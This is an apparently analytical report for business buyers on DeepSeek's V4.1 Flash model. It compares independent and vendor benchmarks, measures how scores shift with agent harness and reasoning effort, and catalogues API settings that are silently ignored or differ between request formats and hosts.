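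DeepSeek's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 put V4.1 Flash closer to GLM-5.3 than independent tests do. DeepSeek reports that GLM-5.3 leads by under 7 points, while Artificial Analysis reports a lead of 15. The public leaderboard's score for GLM-5.3, 41.8, agrees with Artificial Analysis's score for that model. The difference between DeepSeek's score for V4.1 Flash, 31.2, and Artificial Analysis's, 27, could be due to chance, since the test has only 66 tasks and Artificial Analysis runs each one three times.

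The bigger disagreement is over which model is better overall. The launch version beats GLM-5.3 on 11 of 13 tests in DeepSeek's table, but GLM-5.3 wins seven of ten in Artificial Analysis's set. Both results could be accurate, because the two sets contain different mixes of tests. Artificial Analysis's set includes the two tests that the launch version lost in DeepSeek's table, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Humanity's Last Exam, and several others that reward scientific or factual knowledge. DeepSeek's table has more tests of ordinary coding. GLM-5.3 costs over seven times as much per task, so a buyer might accept the launch version's lower score from Artificial Analysis.

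### Factual errors

The lowest score in the first table is on AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining costs nothing. With R, W and D as the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers,

score = R − W, and hallucination rate = W / (W + D).

The hallucination rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know, out of all the questions it failed to get right.

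The launch version scores −5, which means it gave five more wrong answers than right ones per hundred questions and got at most 47.5% right. GLM-5.3 scores 14 and Grok 4.5 scores 25. A company could not safely use V4.1 Flash to answer factual questions from memory without someone checking the answers.

Earlier DeepSeek models did worse. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) reports a score of −23 and a hallucination rate of 96% for the April version of V4 Flash, and −10 and 94% for V4 Pro. If we ignore partly correct answers, the formulas imply that V4 Flash answered about 37% of the questions correctly and 60% incorrectly, and declined only 3%. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has a hallucination rate of 54%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

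V4.1 Flash's lead over V4 Pro's April score is a little surprising, because V4 Pro recalled considerably more facts in DeepSeek's tests of the base models. V4.1 Flash may decline more often when it doesn't know the answer. The score of −5 isn't enough to confirm this, since a model could get it with 47 right answers and 52 wrong ones, or with 20 right and 25 wrong. Those two models would behave very differently in a customer-service chat, so a trial would be more useful if it counted wrong answers and refusals separately.

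### Speed

V4.1 Flash is fast. In mid-September, Yotta Labs reported that Artificial Analysis had measured 214 tokens per second on DeepSeek's API, with 1.17 seconds to the first token. Artificial Analysis's own comparison pages show 194 and 209 tokens per second at other times, with just under a second to the first token. GLM-5.3 Flash ran at 107 tokens per second and GLM-5.3 at 68. Flash-1017, at 230 tokens per second, is slightly faster than the launch version.

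Time to first token is misleading for a model that reasons before it answers, because the first tokens are part of the reasoning. At maximum effort, the launch version takes about 11 seconds to begin its answer and 14 seconds to deliver a 500-token reply. GLM-5.3 takes 33 seconds to begin its answer.

The launch version also uses far more output tokens than Grok 4.5, averaging 89,000 per index task against 27,000. So although it generates tokens nearly four times as fast, it finishes a task only 18% sooner (414 seconds against 505).

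Flash-1017 used 210 million output tokens for the whole index, 17% fewer than the launch version's 253 million, which supports DeepSeek's claim of shorter outputs. It is still wordy compared with similar open models, whose median is 140 million.

### Flash-1017 and its current rivals

Flash-1017 clearly improves on the launch model, scoring 45 against 39 on the revised version 4.3. That ties it with GLM-5.3, and the two also tie on version 5. Flash-1017 has probably overtaken GLM-5.3 Flash, which scored 42 before the revision, because the revision changed the launch model's score by only one point.

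Closed models are a harder test. The next table compares Flash-1017 with models a buyer might consider instead. The overall scores are from version 5, dated 27 October 2026. The scores for six professional fields are from Artificial Analysis' *AIの独立分析*, the Japanese edition of its home page, as of 3 November. Each field score combines the tests that Artificial Analysis considers relevant to that field. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran at high effort, and the home page gives no effort setting for Qwen3.8 Max. The other models ran at maximum effort. A dash means neither the article's text nor the home page's table gives a score.

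| Model | Overall (v5) | Finance | Strategy and operations | Law | Medicine | Engineering | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash-1017 | 32 | 42 | 49 | 38 | 41 | 37 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 37 | 42 | 44 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | 42 | 47 | 36 | 39 | 38 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 42 | 47 | 42 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | – | 45 | 47 | 41 | 41 | 39 | 44 |
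| GPT-6 Luna | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MiniMax-M3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MiMo-V2.5 Flash | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Amazon Ergo | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The five models with field scores have similar averages across the six fields, from 40.2 for GLM-5.3 to 42.8 for Qwen3.8 Max, with Flash-1017 at 41.2. The kind of work matters more than the average. Flash-1017 scores highest of the five in strategy and operations, ten points above Claude Haiku 5.5, but lowest in engineering, five points below Haiku. Most of the other differences are small enough to ignore.

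Haiku's four-point lead on the overall index is partly due to the index's heavy weight on science. Haiku scores 20% on Terminal-Bench-Science and Flash-1017 scores 13%, a gap that accounts for about one of the four points. A company with no scientific work could reasonably discount that part of the lead.

Version 5 also widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one from 3 points to 12. Flash-1017's results don't fit well with the explanation that models trained on public tests did worse on the new private ones. On FrontierCode 2.0, which is private, it scored 28 against the leading model's 46 (61%), the best result of any open-weight model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which is public, it scored only 13 against the leader's 63 (21%). Its main weakness appears to be scientific work, and DeepSeek gave a similar reason for the low score on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

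There is little evidence on the models with dashes. GPT-6 Luna matters most, because OpenAI priced it below V4.1 Flash for everything except cached input. It came out on 22 September, and Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026) reported that it had better benchmark results than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026), a blog post, said the only independent measurement published at launch showed it performing worse than its predecessor. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38 on version 4.3, two points below V4.1 Flash at launch. If GPT-6 Luna is in fact worse, Flash-1017 should be well ahead of it on general ability, but a buyer would want to see both on the same test.

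In one small test, Fronset's *GPT-6 Luna Ties GPT-6 Sol on Financial Scenario Analysis*, Luna scored 8.63 out of 10, GLM-5.3 scored 8.21 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 8.14. The margins of error overlap, so Fronset treats these as ties. But Opus 5.5 scores 26 points higher than GLM-5.3 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, so Fronset's task may be too easy to separate strong models. The result still suggests that Luna is good enough for some routine analysis, where the best choice is the cheapest adequate model.

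Results from older versions of the index give a rough idea of how two other makers' models compare. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that V4 Flash scored higher than MiniMax-M3, so V4.1 Flash probably does too. He also reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B had matched GPT-5.6 Luna. Qwen 3.8 27B has about a twentieth of V4.1 Flash's parameters, so it is an obvious candidate for a company that wants to run a model on its own machines. Amazon's Ergo was released in December, after Artificial Analysis had published the scores in the table.

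At launch, Franzen took the early outside evidence to show that the model offered good value for money but no clear lead in intelligence. By mid-November, the case for its value was weaker. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were still on its cost frontier. V4.1 Flash was off the frontier, meaning that at least one other model scored at least as well for no more money per task. However, Artificial Analysis lists V4.1 Flash at DeepSeek's peak prices, and a company that can do most of its work off-peak would pay half as much.

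## Experiments that vary the agent harness and the reasoning effort

Most of the benchmark scores so far come from a single harness, with the model at its maximum reasoning effort. A company may well use a different harness or choose a lower effort to save money. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, includes an experiment on each choice, using the launch version.

### One model in eight harnesses

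DeepSeek tested six families of harness, including its own DeepSeek Harness, which has three modes. Only the harness changed between runs, along with its instructions, tools and method of managing long conversations. The weights, tasks and sampling settings stayed the same, and all runs used a reasoning effort of 100, a context of a million tokens and a limit of 500 steps. The model attempted each DeepSWE task eight times and each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task three times.

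| Harness | Tools the model gets | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | One command-line tool | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | One command-line tool | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 26 tools, including web search | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | Its own tools | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | A tool for writing programs that call 24 others | 67.6 | 85.8 |
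| Pi | File, command-line and search tools | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | Its own tools, in an adapted format | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | File and command-line tools, plus delegation | 65.5 | 85.0 |

Some spread would appear even if all eight were equally good. The best and worst of eight equal configurations typically end up about 2.85 standard errors apart. Using the average scores, that gives

DeepSWE: 2.85 × √(0.69 × 0.31 / 904) ≈ 4.4 points

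Terminal-Bench: 2.85 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 267) ≈ 5.9 points.

The actual spread between the best and worst harness is 8.7 points on DeepSWE, or about ten of the 113 tasks, and 6.5 points on Terminal-Bench. The harness clearly matters on DeepSWE. The Terminal-Bench spread could be mostly noise, although the same two harnesses lead on both tests.

Only those two have a single tool. Within DeepSeek Harness, going from one tool to 26 lowered the score by 2.1 points on DeepSWE and 4.8 on Terminal-Bench. Extra tools evidently don't help much with tasks that a command line can already do. This result is less relevant to an office agent, which needs tools for email and spreadsheets.

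OpenCode had the lowest DeepSWE score, even though DeepSeek's launch notice, also titled *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, named it as an official partner with full support for the model. It scored only 0.1 points below Codex, a meaningless difference of about one attempt in 904, but its deficit to mini-SWE is real. A buyer can infer from such a partnership that the software works with the model, but not how well the model performs in it.

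Training a model in a harness doesn't guarantee that it will score well in it. DeepSeek trained the model in OpenCode, Pi, several versions of Claude Code and its own harness. The model's DeepSWE scores in OpenCode and Pi were still near the bottom, alongside its score in Codex, which DeepSeek doesn't name among the training harnesses.

DeepSeek also compared four versions of Claude Code. They scored between 68.4 and 69.8 on DeepSWE and between 87.3 and 88.4 on Terminal-Bench, differences small enough to be due to chance. The main table uses version 2.1.251, which had the best DeepSWE score, 69.8, compared with an average of 68.9.

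A harness update can raise costs without changing accuracy. In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, engineers at the Belgian research centre imec found that Claude Code 2.1.233, which DeepSeek didn't test, broke caching. With another model on rented GPUs, 30% of input came from the cache, compared with 97% for the patched release. At DeepSeek's prices, where cached input costs a fiftieth as much as uncached input, the same drop would make input about 15 times as expensive.

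### Whether the spread is small or large

DeepSeek concludes that the model's skills transfer well between harnesses, and credits the variety of its training. The launch version's result in OpenCode partly supports this, since even there it beat the 62.7 that DeepSeek reports for V4 Pro. Some older models varied more between harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE and 49.6% in Codex on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. Those scores come from separate submissions, so the harness may not have been the only difference.

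The 8.7-point difference is large for a buyer choosing between models, since V4.1 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are within 1.2 points of each other on DeepSWE in DeepSeek's launch table. A company that chose V4.1 Flash for its score of 74.2 and then ran it in Codex would get 65.6. Doets noted that the headline score was the best of the eight and told Codex users to plan for the bottom of the range. The headline score comes from mini-SWE, the public leaderboard's harness, so it is useful for comparing models but a poor predictor of how V4.1 Flash will perform in Codex.

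The experiment's bigger gap is that DeepSeek ran no rival models in the eight harnesses. Codex might lower every model's score, or only V4.1 Flash's. Kimi K3's 67.5 in the launch table is higher than V4.1 Flash's score in Codex, but these figures don't show which model would do better if both ran in Codex.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran this kind of comparison with five other models and found that the ranking depended on the harness. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and lost to it by 30 points in Pi. One cause was that Pi sets no default time limit on commands, so when a command hung, the model got no error message and waited. GPT-6 Astra usually avoided this by setting its own time limits.

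A developer's own harness wasn't always the best one for its models. V4 Pro, the only DeepSeek model in the grid, scored lowest in DeepSeek Harness on two of the three benchmarks, each time more than 10 points below its score in the best harness. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored highest in DeepSeek Harness, but solved only six tasks. V4.1 Flash might behave differently because DeepSeek trained it in more harnesses, but DeepSeek Harness isn't necessarily the safe choice for it.

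The order of the eight may also have changed since September. DeepSeek says it optimised Flash-1017 for DeepSeek Harness and for Tencent's CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, but the experiment did not include either Tencent product. DeepSeek also claims a better balance of performance and cost "across multiple harnesses" but has not published an updated table. Only the October DeepSWE score can be compared directly with the September table, because it also comes from mini-SWE.

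### Outside tests

One outside study, *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), ran V4.1 Flash in both Codex and DeepSeek Harness on assistant tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark. In two rounds of 288 attempts per harness, the model completed 30 and 26 in Codex, and 25 and 22 in DeepSeek Harness. Results varied almost as much between rounds in the same harness as between harnesses, so they are no reason to prefer Codex. But in DeepSeek's own experiment, all three modes of DeepSeek Harness beat Codex on both tests. That lead did not appear in the outside study, so it may not carry over to other kinds of work.

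In studies of other models, the harness has more often changed the cost than the success rate. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for open-weight models on a coding benchmark. Engineers at imec found the same with GLM-5.3 Flash, one of V4.1 Flash's closest rivals. It solved 33 of 64 coding tasks in Codex and 32 in Claude Code, but the GPUs cost $22.80 for the Codex run and $45 for the Claude Code run. In Claude Code, the model read two and a half times as many input tokens and wrote nearly twice as many output tokens.

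V4 Flash, the direct predecessor, shows a similar pattern. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) had it build games at maximum effort in both Claude Code and Codex. It completed 18 of 47 tasks in each harness and used 45% fewer output tokens in Codex. Only ten tasks were completed in both. Some of that difference would probably appear between two runs in the same harness, but equal averages still don't guarantee that switching harnesses won't hurt performance on a particular job.

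Dash (2026), in *Finding the Best Harness for DeepSeek V4 Flash*, tested V4.1 Flash's predecessor on 30 office workflows in eight harnesses. Dash works for Composio, whose tools every harness in the test used. The number of tasks completed ranged from 14 in OpenCode to 20 in Pi, but with so few tasks, chance could produce that spread. Pi also ran with a different reasoning setting. The cost differences are more convincing. Claude Code and DeepAgents each completed 16 tasks, but the cost per completed task was $0.195 in Claude Code and $0.045 in DeepAgents. Only 1.5% of Claude Code's tokens came from the cache.

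*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), which tested a Qwen model and a MiniMax model, reports the most extreme difference between harnesses. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness, although the agents took a similar number of turns. Differences in how the two programs count tokens may explain part of this gap. Switching harnesses changed the success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points, compared with 4 to 10 for switching models.

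DeepSeek's harness table has no token counts or costs. That may be the more important omission for a company considering the model because it is cheap, since two harnesses with nearly the same score could cost very different amounts to run.

### What more reasoning buys

In the second experiment, DeepSeek varied only the reasoning effort, from 25 to 100. It ran DeepSWE in mini-SWE and Terminal-Bench in the Minimal mode of its own harness.

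| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 66.0 | 74.2 | 8.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.4 | 90.6 | 8.2 |
| Average of eight reasoning tests | 67.1 | 76.3 | 9.2 |

The model wrote roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens at a reasoning effort of 100 as at 25. According to DeepSeek, settings between 60 and 80 keep most of the accuracy of the maximum while using less than half as many tokens. The last step up to 100 makes agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long and brings what DeepSeek calls "only marginal improvements".

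These figures also suggest that very low settings produce only slightly less output than middle ones. If the model writes about 40% as much at 25 as at 100, and just under half as much at 60 to 80, then dropping from the middle of the range to 25 cuts output by at most a fifth. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek's ratios are averages over different tests. It still makes the middle settings the natural starting point, and these include the "high" preset in DeepSeek's API, which corresponds to 75.

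The gains depend heavily on the task. The score on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, rose from 25.3 to 65.6, which accounts for more than half of the average gain across the eight reasoning tests. Scores rose by only 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and 2.6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. A company that uses the model mainly for routine questions would pay for the extra tokens and probably notice no difference.

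The launch version scored 66.0 at effort 25 in mini-SWE and 65.6 at effort 100 in Codex. On this benchmark, choosing the right harness improved the score as much as going from the lowest effort setting to the highest.

### How training produced the effort setting

The setting works because DeepSeek trained the model to associate a number with a length of reasoning. This happened during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. A line at the top of each prompt gave the effort level as a number from 1 to 100. The model then attempted the same task several times at each of a few levels, and lost some reward for every token of reasoning:

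penalty = k(b) × (reasoning tokens / reference length), up to a fixed cap.

Here b is the effort level and k(b) is the price of a token at that level. The price falls exponentially as effort rises:

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ).

At the lowest effort level, b_min, the penalty per token is k₀. Each increase of τ in the effort level reduces the penalty to about 37% of its previous value. DeepSeek doesn't give the value of τ, but if it were 25, the penalty at effort 100 would be a twentieth of the penalty at effort 25. At low effort, long reasoning is therefore worthwhile only if it greatly improves the chance of a correct answer.

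DeepSeek compared each attempt only with other attempts at the same task and effort level. Otherwise, it could have compared a short attempt at effort 25 with a long one at effort 100, and the model might have learned to produce attempts of the same length at every level.

The exponential form has a practical purpose. Suppose that each additional token of reasoning helps less than the one before, and that this benefit also shrinks exponentially. The best place to stop is where the benefit of one more token equals its price. Solving for that point gives a length that rises in a straight line with the effort level:

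extra tokens = (s / τ) × increase in effort,

where s measures how slowly the benefit of further reasoning fades on a given problem. On hard problems it fades slowly, so the same change in the setting adds more tokens. The measurements fit this. Between 25 and 100, the average response grew by about 6,800 tokens on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition on which the model reaches 100%, and by about 57,000 on MathArena Apex.

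DeepSeek acknowledges that the straight line is only a rough guide for agents, because runs also differ in their number of turns. The jump in length just before 100 is one sign of this. The effort setting also does not cap tokens, so a company that needs a firm spending limit has to set one separately.

### Effort in different harnesses

The appendix of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* repeats the effort experiment on both coding tests in Claude Code, mini-SWE and the Minimal mode of DeepSeek Harness. In all six combinations, more effort meant longer runs. Accuracy rose overall, but in most combinations it levelled off or dipped at some of the middle settings, so the trade between accuracy and cost was less smooth than DeepSeek describes in the main text. With three attempts per task on Terminal-Bench, some of the dips there are probably noise.

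The effect of extra reasoning effort also differed across the three harnesses. On DeepSWE, the Minimal mode started with the lowest score, gained the most and used the most additional tokens. Claude Code gained the least and used comparatively few extra tokens. A Claude Code user who sets the launch version to maximum effort should therefore expect a smaller improvement than the 8.2 points in mini-SWE, and a smaller increase in output. DeepSeek's October notes give no scores at lower effort for Flash-1017, whose shorter outputs may have changed the trade-off between score and token use.

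## What the documentation and change log show about compatibility

Developers can usually switch a program that already uses a language model to V4.1 Flash by changing the address it calls, the API key and the model name. For most codebases, according to Yotta Labs, "that's a one-line change". Getting a first answer is about that easy, but problems tend to appear later because DeepSeek's API accepts many settings and then ignores them without returning an error.

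### Three request formats

DeepSeek accepts requests in three formats: OpenAI's Chat Completions, which most AI frameworks support; OpenAI's newer Responses, which Codex uses; and Anthropic's Messages, which Claude Code uses. The name for V4.1 Flash is deepseek-flash in all three. The old names for V4 Flash still work, but DeepSeek describes this as temporary.

The table compares the formats using four DeepSeek documents: *Chat Completions API*, *Responses API*, *Using the Responses API* (a guide written for the V4 models) and *Using the Anthropic API*. Error 400 is the standard web code for a request that a server rejects as invalid.

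| Feature | Chat Completions | Responses | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns of a conversation | The program resends them | The program resends them | The program resends them |
| Temperature (randomness) | No effect while the model reasons | No effect while the model reasons | No effect while the model reasons |
| Cap on output tokens | Works | Works | Works, except in some Claude Code and OpenCode requests |
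| Forcing a tool call | Error 400 while the model reasons | Works, with no exception listed | Error 400 while the model reasons |
| JSON output | Valid JSON, but no fixed fields | JSON that follows a schema | No setting listed |
| Images | In user messages and tool results | In user messages and tool results | In user messages and tool results |

Claude Code users can end up on the wrong model without noticing. In the Messages format, DeepSeek maps Claude's Sonnet and Haiku model names to deepseek-flash, but it maps any name that starts with "claude-opus" to V4 Pro. At peak rates, V4 Pro costs 4.4 times as much as V4.1 Flash for uncached input and 3.3 times as much for output. V4 Pro also can't process images, so DeepSeek replaces each one with the words "[Unsupported Image]". A team that ran its trial with Opus still selected would be evaluating V4 Pro, the older model. Entering deepseek-flash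 as the model name prevents this.

Programs that use the Responses format can lose earlier turns of a conversation with DeepSeek's API. OpenAI's service can store past turns, so some programs send only the newest message and the ID of the previous response. DeepSeek doesn't store past turns and ignores the ID. If a user asks "And what does the second supplier charge?", the model receives only that sentence, and the API returns an answer instead of an error.

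Token counts also differ between formats. The main input figure includes cached tokens in Chat Completions and Responses but excludes them in Messages, so the program has to add them. One of DeepSeek's examples shows 2,912 uncached and 256 cached tokens, for a total of 3,168. The gap is far larger for agents. In the 20-step example at the start, a dashboard that read only the main Messages figure could miss up to 93% of the input.

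### The limit on simultaneous requests

According to DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation*, each account can have 2,500 requests to deepseek-flash running at once, or 500 to V4 Pro. A request counts from the moment the program sends it until the answer is complete. All of an account's API keys share the limit, and any request above it gets error 429. The number of new requests an account can send each second therefore depends on how long each one takes:

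requests per second = 2,500 / seconds per request.

Artificial Analysis measured about 14 seconds for a 500-token reply from the launch version at maximum effort. At that speed, DeepSeek's account limit would allow about 180 new requests per second. A request that writes 60,000 tokens at 230 tokens per second takes over four minutes, which reduces that to fewer than ten per second. Few companies will reach either figure in daily use, but one department's overnight batch job could block everyone else on the account. DeepSeek raises the limit on request at no extra charge.

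When its servers are busy, DeepSeek sends blank lines or comments to keep the connection open, and a program that reads the raw response has to skip them. If the model hasn't started processing the request after ten minutes, DeepSeek closes the connection. It can also cut an answer short for lack of capacity, in which case it returns its own stop reason, "insufficient_system_resource". A program that checks only for the usual stop reasons may treat an incomplete answer as complete.

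A program can also attach an ID for each of its users, and DeepSeek then keeps their caches separate for privacy. If every employee has a separate ID, DeepSeek can't reuse one employee's cache for another, so it would probably bill the same company instructions at the uncached rate at least once per employee.

### Settings that do nothing

V4.1 Flash reasons before it answers, which DeepSeek calls thinking mode, unless the request selects non-thinking mode. In thinking mode, setting the temperature to zero does not make answers more repeatable. DeepSeek also ignores the two penalties that discourage repeated words, according to its *Thinking Mode*. Spring AI, a Java framework, still includes both penalties in its DeepSeek options, so a developer could tune them without any effect.

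DeepSeek also ignores the setting in Anthropic's format that limits how many tokens a model may use for reasoning. It does apply the cap on total output, but for certain requests from Claude Code and OpenCode, it may raise the cap above what the request specifies. Companies that use these two harnesses therefore can't rely on the cap to control spending.

### Tool calls

The error that developers are most likely to meet with agents concerns the model's reasoning:

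1. The model reasons, then asks the harness to run a tool, such as a database search.
2. The harness runs the tool and sends back the whole conversation with the result.
3. DeepSeek expects that conversation to include the reasoning from step 1, which its Chat Completions format returns in an additional field called reasoning_content.
4. Code written for another company's model may not know this field and so leave it out. The API then returns error 400.

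DeepSeek set out this rule for the V4 models, and its guide to the Messages format has a similar one. In the guide, DeepSeek adds that its service may recover missing reasoning from the tool call IDs, but warns developers not to depend on this. A harness that leaves out the reasoning could therefore pass a short trial and fail in production.

Some programs force the model to call a particular tool, often to get answers in a fixed format. In Chat Completions and Messages, this fails in thinking mode, which is the default, so these programs have to turn it off. If the program also uses DeepSeek's new web tools, described below, DeepSeek may treat the forced call as optional instead of rejecting it.

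In the Messages format, DeepSeek also ignores the flag that marks a tool result as an error. If a database search fails and the harness returns an empty result with the error flag set, the model may respond as if there were no matching records, so the harness has to put the error in the result's text. DeepSeek also ignores the option to allow only one tool call at a time, so the harness must be able to handle several at once.

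The model doesn't always write valid JSON for a tool's inputs, and it may invent inputs that the tool doesn't have. DeepSeek tells developers to check the inputs before running the tool. Its strict mode makes the inputs follow the tool's definition, but this mode is still in beta.

In the Responses format, DeepSeek ignores OpenAI's built-in tools for searching files, running code and operating a computer. It returns an error for custom tools other than apply_patch, which Codex uses to edit files. Codex should therefore work, but an office assistant built on OpenAI's file search would lose access to its files and receive no error message.

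Sometimes the limitation is in the framework. LlamaIndex's *DeepSeek LLM*, which documents a connector for TypeScript programs, lists no support for tool calls or for the JSON setting, although DeepSeek's API offers both. If the model never calls a tool, the connector may be the cause, so it's worth checking first.

### Empty answers

V4.1 Flash can return an empty answer for two quite different reasons.

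One is a small output limit. A program that sorts customer emails might allow 50 tokens per answer, which is plenty for a model that answers at once. V4.1 Flash reasons first, and its reasoning tokens count towards the limit. It stops after 50 tokens, still reasoning, and the program receives an empty answer with the stop reason "length". According to vLLM's self-hosting guide, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, this "reads as a broken model and is not". The program should either turn reasoning off or allow many more tokens. If it sets no limit, DeepSeek's API allows 64,000 tokens in thinking mode, or 128,000 at maximum effort.

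The other is JSON mode in Chat Completions. The program has to turn the mode on and ask for JSON in the prompt. If DeepSeek can't recognise the model's output as JSON, the API replaces it with spaces. The stop reason can then be "stop", as for a normal answer, so a program that checks only for "length" will miss the failure.

Chat Completions may return valid JSON with the wrong fields, because it doesn't let a program specify them. The Responses format does, so it is better for software that feeds answers straight into a database. Other hosts may behave differently. APIYI, a reseller, found that its service accepted requests with the JSON setting for an earlier DeepSeek model, but the setting had no effect. It recommended tool calls instead.

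### Images

The API accepts JPEG, PNG, GIF and WebP images of up to 32 MiB each, or 64 MiB if the program uploads them first. DeepSeek shrinks large images to about the number of pixels in a 1300 × 1300 picture, so that no image takes more than 1,024 tokens.

This keeps costs down but can make small print illegible. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels, and DeepSeek reduces it to 1.7 million, or about 132 dots per inch. That may be enough for an ordinary letter but not for the footnotes of a contract or the labels on an engineering drawing. Sending the page as four quarter-page images would preserve about 264 dots per inch but use up to four times as many tokens.

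### Prompt encoding on a company's own servers

Companies that download the weights must also handle prompt formatting, which the API does for them. The model reads one continuous text, so the server must convert messages, tools and settings into the exact layout used in training. Most open models come with a chat template for this, a short Jinja script that serving software can run automatically. DeepSeek includes no such template with either version of V4.1 Flash and provides its own encoding program instead.

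vLLM users don't need a template, because vLLM's deepseek_v41 setting applies the right encoding. Other software that expects a template, such as a script for further training, would still need DeepSeek's program. A template borrowed from an older DeepSeek model might appear to work, but the model wasn't trained on that layout and would probably give worse answers.

The server also has to convert V4.1 Flash's tool calls to the standard form, because the model writes them as tagged blocks, not as JSON. vLLM has a parser for this. Without it, the harness would receive the tool call as ordinary text and never run the tool. vLLM recommends one text request and one image request as a first test, because images take a separate path through the software. It would be sensible to test a tool call too.

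### What "high" effort means

Most software sets the reasoning effort with a word instead of a number, and DeepSeek's API and vLLM translate the same words into different numbers.

| Setting | DeepSeek's API | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| none | No reasoning | No reasoning |
| minimal | 50 | Rejected |
| low | 50 | 25 |
| medium | 75 | Rejected |
| high | 75 | 50 |
| xhigh | 75 | 75 |
| max | 100 | 100 |
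| Nothing set | 75 | 50 |

The "high" setting means an effort of 75 on DeepSeek's API but 50 on vLLM. If a company tests the model on the API and then moves it to its own vLLM servers with the same setting, the model will reason less and probably make more mistakes on hard tasks. The company may blame its hardware or the downloaded files. vLLM also accepts whole numbers, so setting the effort to 75 restores the original level.

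DeepSeek's API offers only three reasoning levels: 50, 75 and 100. The lowest level in DeepSeek's experiment on reasoning effort, 25, is therefore available only to companies that run the weights themselves or use a host that offers it.

Frameworks and hosts add their own rules for reasoning effort. Agno, an agent framework, lists only "high" and "max" as valid, which leaves out the cheapest level. Inspect, a testing framework from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), changes "minimal" to "low" before it sends a request. Doubleword's *Reasoning effort* shows that this host accepts all seven words for V4.1 Flash, including the two that vLLM rejects. A company that changes host should compare reasoning token counts on the same tasks, since the same word may no longer mean the same effort.

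vLLM writes the effort number at the start of the conversation. Changing it partway through would therefore alter the beginning of the text, and the server could probably no longer reuse the cache.

### The plan to withdraw V4 Pro

On 10 September, DeepSeek announced in its launch notice, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, that V4.1 Flash would answer all requests to V4 Pro from 04:00 UTC on 14 September until a V4.1 Pro came out. DeepSeek would charge for these requests at the lower V4.1 Flash price. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reported the same plan, based on a notice to API users.

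The Hacker News user lionkor (2026) posted DeepSeek's email to customers under the title *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*. In the email, DeepSeek described V4 Pro's withdrawal date as a postponement, so it had evidently planned to withdraw the model sooner. It also invited customers to report any problems they found when comparing V4 Pro with V4.1 Flash.

Customers had four days to do so, whereas DeepSeek gave three months' notice before it retired two older API names in July. Programs that called V4 Pro would have kept running without an error, but with a model that, in DeepSeek's own tests, is worse at answering factual questions from memory.

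DeepSeek dropped the plan before the deadline and said it would keep V4 Pro available after 14 September at the same price, "in response to user demand". It didn't describe the complaints, so there is no way to tell whether customers had found worse results or wanted more time. It set no end date for V4 Pro and promised only to give notice of any change.

### Whether a company can pin a version

In October, DeepSeek moved the name deepseek-flash to Flash-1017 without giving API customers a choice. The company normally updates its models this way. Its change log records eleven changes to the model behind an earlier name, deepseek-chat, between May 2024 and April 2026. V4 Flash and V4 Pro each received new weights under an existing name this summer. A rare exception was V3.2-Speciale, an experimental model that DeepSeek put at its own address in December 2025, with an expiry date two weeks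 later.

API customers can't pin a version of V4.1 Flash. The Chat Completions reference lists only two model names, deepseek-flash and deepseek-v4-pro, and neither includes a date. Responses don't identify the version either; in DeepSeek's example, the model field contains only "deepseek-flash". Each response does include a "system fingerprint", a code for the set-up that produced it. The code may change for reasons unrelated to the weights, but a change is a good reason to rerun test tasks. Before launch, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed the dated version behind each name, so that page is worth checking by hand.

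A company that needs a fixed version can download either set of weights. The vLLM command is the same for both apart from the model name. Keeping a private copy also protects against DeepSeek removing the files.

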